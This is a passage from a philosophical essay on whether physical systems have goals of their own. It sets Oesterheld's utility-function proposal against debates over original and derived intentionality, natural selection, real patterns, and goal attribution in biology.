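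The score is probably the best interpretation of what Oesterheld says, but he needs it only if physical things have no goals of their own. When he equates intention with purpose, he cites Dennett, who argues that even people's purposes come from outside them.

### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A belief can be about horses, and a desire is about whatever would satisfy it. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody wrote it as a reminder to buy milk, so philosophers say it has *derived* intentionality. A thing with *original* intentionality would not get its meaning or purpose from anything else.

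Dennett describes a series of artefacts to show why people think that only minds have original intentionality. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for readers. A computer that uses the encyclopedia's text to answer typed questions may feel like a person to talk to, but it is still a tool. A chess computer tries to beat its opponent and keeps its plans hidden, yet many people would say that this goal, too, is only borrowed from its makers. Dennett finds it persuasive to conclude from such examples that no machine, however clever, could ever have a goal of its own, but he says that this isn't really an argument.

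Anyone who accepts the conclusion reads a machine's utility function as the goal of whoever made or used the machine, and a person's utility function as the person's own goal. This would fit the Roomba's designers and the smoker well enough, but it requires a difference between people and machines that remains as machines improve.

### A robot built to last until 2401

Dennett tests this with the robot that looks after its sleeping owner. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for about 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation would be simpler, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant mobile robot.

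Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognise dangers, and decide when to cooperate with other robots that need the same fuel. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may be foolish. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

Dennett's opponents have to say that the robot never really plans or decides anything and has only the purpose you gave it. Dennett answers that the same reasoning applies to us. The biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as survival machines for their genes. A gene can't notice a predator and run away, so genes did better in bodies with brains that could. Animals with those brains now make plans of their own, some of which do nothing for their genes. If the robot's goals are merely derived because you built it to preserve you, then ours are too, since natural selection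 built us to preserve our genes.

One could avoid this conclusion by granting that the robot has original goals. Dennett prefers to say that our goals are derived from natural selection and no less real for that. But natural selection has no foresight and doesn't represent anything, so one might ask where its purposes come from. Dennett thinks natural selection is a good place for the chain of derived goals to end because it has no mind. If the chain ended in another mind, we would have to ask where that mind got its goals.

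This also means that nobody wrote down what our parts are for. A frog catches flies by flicking its tongue at small dark things that move, and it will swallow a lead pellet tossed its way. When it does, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly, or correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. Dennett thinks we should look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of the frog's design. But if two are equally well supported, he thinks no deeper fact settles which is right, and he says the same about human thoughts.

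Oesterheld's formula would give some weight to the goal of eating flies and some to the goal of swallowing small dark things. We would normally take these weights to mean we are unsure what the frog wants. If Dennett is right, we could know everything about the frog and its ancestors and still have no reason to drop either goal.

### Philosophers who think minds are different

Dennett names John Searle, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Saul Kripke among his opponents. He says they all believe there is a fact about what a person means, even if nobody else can find it out.

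In Searle's best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols. By following the rules, this person could write perfect answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. Critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. The example is also less convincing for the robot, which has to find real fuel and avoid real dangers, not only answer questions.

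A calculator that gives 5 as the answer to 68 + 57 may be broken, or its designer may have wanted a function that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for all others. Kripke says that the calculator as a physical object doesn't settle this, and that whether it is malfunctioning depends on what the designer intended. It would be strange to say that what a person means depends on a designer's intentions. Kripke imagines someone replying to a sceptic that they surely know directly that they mean addition by "plus" and don't have to form a hypothesis about it, and he sympathises with this reply.

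Dennett thinks that if natural selection made us, we have to give up our confidence that we know exactly what our thoughts mean. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food, though it surely has no idea that this is the purpose. People can usually say why they are doing something, and Dennett accepts that this is a great difference. But he denies that being able to give a reason guarantees that we know exactly what we mean.

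Fodor tries to find a physical fact that settles the meaning of a thought. Suppose somebody sees a cow in the distance and thinks "horse". Both cows and horses can cause this thought, so Fodor has to explain why it means "horse" rather than "horse or cow". He answers that cows cause the thought only because the person mistakes them for horses, while horses would cause it even if cows didn't. Dennett objects that the thought might still mean "horse or similar-looking animal", in which case the person has not made a mistake.

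Dretske accepts that the coin detector's states mean only what its users want them to mean. But he thinks an animal that learns from experience can acquire an inner state with a function of its own, because the function comes from what the state has done for the animal. He allows that an artefact could get original intentionality this way too, though not when it is first made. The survival robot might then start out with its owner's purpose and acquire purposes of its own after years of learning.

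Fodor objects that nobody can say when learning ends. Dretske's account requires a training period in which a state acquires its meaning, then a period in which the animal can use it wrongly, and any line between the two seems arbitrary. Dennett adds that evolution is also a process of trial and error. If learning can give a state its own function during one animal's life, selection could do the same over the history of a species. That seems right, but it doesn't clearly favour Dennett, because it could also mean that evolution gives animals goals of their own.

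### What natural selection settles

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection matters for understanding minds, but thinks it leaves much less indeterminate than he believes. In her view, what something was selected for is a historical fact, which is determinate even though we may have poor evidence about it.

Philosophers who think that meaning is indeterminate often point out that we can change our account of what somebody believes if we also change our account of what they want, so Alice's call at poker could come from either of two opposite goals. Millikan says that we can't do this with natural selection. It has no beliefs, so we can't save a wrong account of what it selected by supposing that it was misinformed.

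She accepts that some purposes are unclear, but thinks the unclarity is limited to particular cases. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, so its shape may not be simply "for" either one. A species may also face opposite selection pressures in an ice age and a warm period. She rules out the idea that the frog's eye signals only a dark speck, because the speck's darkness doesn't help the frog survive. It remains vague whether the eye signals a fly, food or certain protein molecules. Her account answers much of Dennett's point but not all of it, since we could assign a different utility function to each of these descriptions.

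Millikan uses an analogy to explain her practical reason for asking about origins. Suppose you can see a tiny corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, we see a small part of an animal's behaviour and expect the rest to make sense too. Millikan thinks this expectation is reasonable because natural selection has favoured animals that behave sensibly. She therefore thinks the intentional stance depends on the design stance.

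Her account also distinguishes a goal from a reliable effect. James adores children and animals, so he sincerely praises everyone's children and pets, and people warm to him. We can predict that he will win people over, but he isn't trying to, any more than we try to flatten the carpet when we walk on it. Somebody who wanted James to be popular would have good reason to choose a brain like his, so under Oesterheld's calculation, his charm would be evidence that popularity is his goal.

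According to Millikan, true intentions can exist in a physical world, and they depend on what evolution and learning have designed a creature to do. Where an injury or an unusual situation disrupts that design, some of the creature's inner states may have no definite meaning. On this view, a structure such as 101 has no intentions because it did not arise through selection. A cellular automaton could contain intentions only if some of its patterns arose through a process like natural selection.

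### Can natural selection hand down a purpose?

Dennett and Millikan both give natural selection a role like a designer's, and several philosophers doubt that it can support Dennett's conclusion. Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) that Dennett conflates four claims: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They think he fails to establish any of these for human thoughts. They also point out that even if our thoughts got their meaning from language, rather than the reverse, language would then have a meaning that it didn't get from anything else.

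The difficulty is clearest at the end of Dennett's chain. A shopping list can get its meaning from the shopper because the shopper has thoughts about milk, but genes have no thoughts that could give ours their meaning. Natural selection explains why humans came to have brains that can think about milk, but that doesn't mean our thoughts got their meaning from it. They might be the first things in the chain to be about anything. Dennett can reply that he calls natural selection the original source only in the sense that its purposes come from nowhere else. But his opponents could accept that claim about where our minds came from and still say that our thoughts have a meaning of their own.

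Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, makes a similar distinction with a white shirt. The shirt is still white this evening partly because its owner didn't spill coffee on it this morning, but nobody would say that its colour derives from the owner's care. To put humans and computers in the same position, Dennett must show that natural selection is enough to explain what our minds are supposed to do, just as a programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer is supposed to do.

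Nanay first asks whether selection explains an individual's traits at all. Suppose an animal has a useful mutation that her brother lacks. He dies, and she passes the mutation on to her daughter. Sober argued that the daughter has the trait because she inherited her mother's mutation, and that her uncle's death made no difference to her. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection can explain such traits when its effects build up over many generations, and Nanay leaves the dispute open. He also notes that Dennett doesn't have to explain any particular person's mind, since it would be enough if selection explained why minds like ours are common in the human population.

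Nanay's other objection is about how to classify parts of the body. A designer can give a function to a single corkscrew, but natural selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not yours, so we have to show that your heart is the same kind of thing as theirs. If we classify them by their function of pumping blood, we assume what we wanted to explain. We can't classify them by shape either, because a fish's heart has a different structure from a bird's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. We could classify organs by whether they come from copies of the same genes, but then an eagle's wing would be the same kind of thing as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. We could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks we would have to use the function to decide how recent they must be.

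This circle may be avoidable. A biologist could trace the eagle's ancestors and ask, for each period, which differences in their forelimbs affected how many young they left. At some point, the differences that mattered would no longer concern walking. The biologist could find this out before deciding whether to call the limb a leg or a wing. But Nanay is right that a designer can give a function to a single object in one step, while natural selection works on a long line of different individuals.

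Another objection is that natural selection doesn't resemble an agent closely enough. Von Bülow, in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014), agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would miss real patterns in evolution. But when we treat "Mother Nature" as an agent, her supposed beliefs explain nothing, because she does whatever she "desires". Von Bülow therefore proposes a simpler stance for selection. Millikan makes the same objection using the eye. We could say that Nature wanted animals to see and believed that certain optical principles would achieve this, but the belief adds nothing to the explanation.

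Natural selection can spread a trait without any forecast of the trait's effects. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has an inherited variant whose carriers leave 5 per cent more descendants per generation than those with the alternative. After 100 generations, about 57 per cent of the population has it, and after 200, more than 99 per cent does. The variant spreads because of the descendants its carriers actually leave, whereas Oesterheld's chooser, like the person with the box of pebbles, needs an idea of what each structure will do.

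### The chooser's own goal

If even natural selection lacks a goal in the full sense, the chooser reading has a problem. Suppose a cushion's goal is the goal Alice had when she chose it. Alice is a physical structure too, so by the same rule her goal is the goal of whatever chose her. If natural selection chose her, the rule requires something to have chosen natural selection, but nothing did.

If the chain goes back forever, the history of the cushion needs an infinite past. If the chain ends in something with a goal of its own, the system reading is true of at least that thing. If it ends in something without a goal, goals must appear somewhere along the chain without coming from an earlier goal. It is hard to see why they couldn't first appear in Alice, who can imagine a warm room and take steps to get one.

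Oesterheld's chooser avoids this regress because it isn't part of the world. We stipulate that it wants *u*, so no further chooser is needed. But we still have to say what the stipulation means. The calculation in the example with eight structures uses only the probability that a chooser picks each structure, so if we deleted the word "wants" and kept these probabilities, every posterior would stay the same.

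The hypothetical chooser therefore has no intention that we could pass on to the structure. It only converts the structure's suitability for *u* into a likelihood. That is a good use for it, but the posterior is then once again a score of how well the structure fits *u*.

Oesterheld says that "we" only imagine a structure's real utility function, but we are structures too. If things had goals only when somebody imagined a chooser for them, somebody else would have to imagine one for us. Oesterheld can answer that the result doesn't depend on anyone working it out. Once we fix the prior and the likelihood, every structure has a definite posterior for every utility function, just as a large number has definite prime factors before anyone finds them. But two people with different priors can still get different results without either being wrong about the structure.

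### Gliders, robots and dogs

Oesterheld's first step may also be too quick. The fact that nothing exists but the structure doesn't imply that there are no intentions. The Game of Life contains only live and dead cells, and its update rule doesn't mention the gliders that travel across the grid, but the gliders still exist.

In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses the Game of Life to argue that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all of it. He has since explained that many people wrongly thought he was dismissing intentionality. He thinks the patterns we describe with words like "believes" and "wants" are real in their own way, and that beings who never discovered them would be missing something important.

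Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, each in one of four directions. A complete list of the moves takes 2,000 binary digits. Suppose we also have a map of the dirt, and "it moves towards the nearest dirt" correctly predicts 900 of the moves. We then need to list only the 100 exceptions, which takes about 630 digits. If the robot moved at random, the same description would be right about a quarter of the time, and listing the exceptions would take as many digits as the complete list. The saving of almost 1,400 digits is a fact about the robot's movements, whether or not anyone notices it.

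This kind of realism doesn't guarantee a single answer. Two descriptions could save the same number of digits and make different mistakes, and Dennett accepts that there might be no further fact about which is correct. Still, a utility function with a high score of fit could describe a pattern that exists in the world, although the pattern need not be an intention, as James's charm shows.

A physicist with no concept of goals or wanting could still arrive at something like a goal by making physical predictions. Suppose the physicist studies a dog that starts halfway between two park gates 200 metres apart. In every trial so far, the dog has reached the gate its owner enters through within 30 seconds, and it has never run faster than 5 metres per second. The physicist knows that the owner will enter through the left gate and wants to predict where the dog will be after 20 seconds. The dog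 will then have at most 10 seconds left to reach that gate, so it must be within 50 metres of it. The physicist has worked backwards from where the dog will end up, as we do when we explain behaviour by a goal.

Now suppose the dog sees its owner approaching the left gate and starts running. The owner then walks behind a thick wall to the right gate, and the dog can't see, hear or smell this happen. The physicist knows that nothing that could affect the dog has changed, and so predicts that it will run to the left gate, just as it would if its owner were still coming that way. The rest of us would say that the dog wants to meet its owner and has a false belief about where to go. The physicist makes the same prediction from the dog's past behaviour and the fact that a physical influence has to reach the dog to affect it.

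This doesn't show that the dog has thoughts like ours. A marble in a bowl also ends up in the same place from many starting points, and we could infer a goal from that too. But we already have a short physical description of the marble, so talking about its goal doesn't make it easier to predict. Anyone who had to predict the dog from its individual nerve cells, however, would find the goal very useful.

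### Goals in biology

If people find goals useful, they may also see them where there are none. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes this possibility seriously. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes in things that have none. Biologists and philosophers have called many different processes goal-directed, including the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the control of body temperature and the migration of birds. Explaining one doesn't help explain the others. Okasha suspects they may have little in common except that they all remind us of somebody trying to achieve something.

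Okasha thinks some talk of goals is justified. When biologists say that an organism is "trying" to reproduce, they treat it as a single agent, and this works only if its traits serve the same end. Okasha calls this *unity of purpose*. Only a whole bird can have a goal, although its wings and eyes can each have a function. Most organisms have this unity to a high degree, so Okasha says that describing them as agents captures a real pattern in nature.

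The exceptions show that the pattern can be absent. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself there with its jaws. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke can complete its life cycle inside the sheep. The ant's foraging still serves its own survival and reproduction, but its climbing serves the fluke's. A single utility function that rewards foraging by day and climbing by night would fit everything the ant does, but it would hide the conflict between ant and fluke that explains the behaviour.

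Okasha also thinks that a system's behaviour alone is far from enough to determine its goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about people. The hunting spider *Portia* seems to plan its route, taking long detours around obstacles to reach its prey even when it has to lose sight of the prey on the way. Experiments showed that it chooses its direction at each moment by following a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Describing the spider as planning its route would let us predict many of its movements, but it would be wrong about how the spider finds its way.

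Okasha thinks the most promising way to defend the view that goals are objective facts is to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The state need not be conscious. For example, an animal might compare a representation of where it wants to be with where it is, and move to reduce the difference. He doubts that this will cover every process that biologists have called goal-directed. Some people argue that a tadpole's genes represent the adult frog, but this is more controversial than the idea that brains represent the world.

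Any such state is part of the structure, so Oesterheld's claim that only the structure exists doesn't rule it out. A thermostat with a dial has a very simple version, because it compares the setting with the room's temperature. Searle would say that the setting means 20 degrees only to us, and Dennett would say that our own inner states get their meaning in a similar way. But they could agree that the thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees because of where the dial is, and that turning the dial up would make it keep the room warmer.
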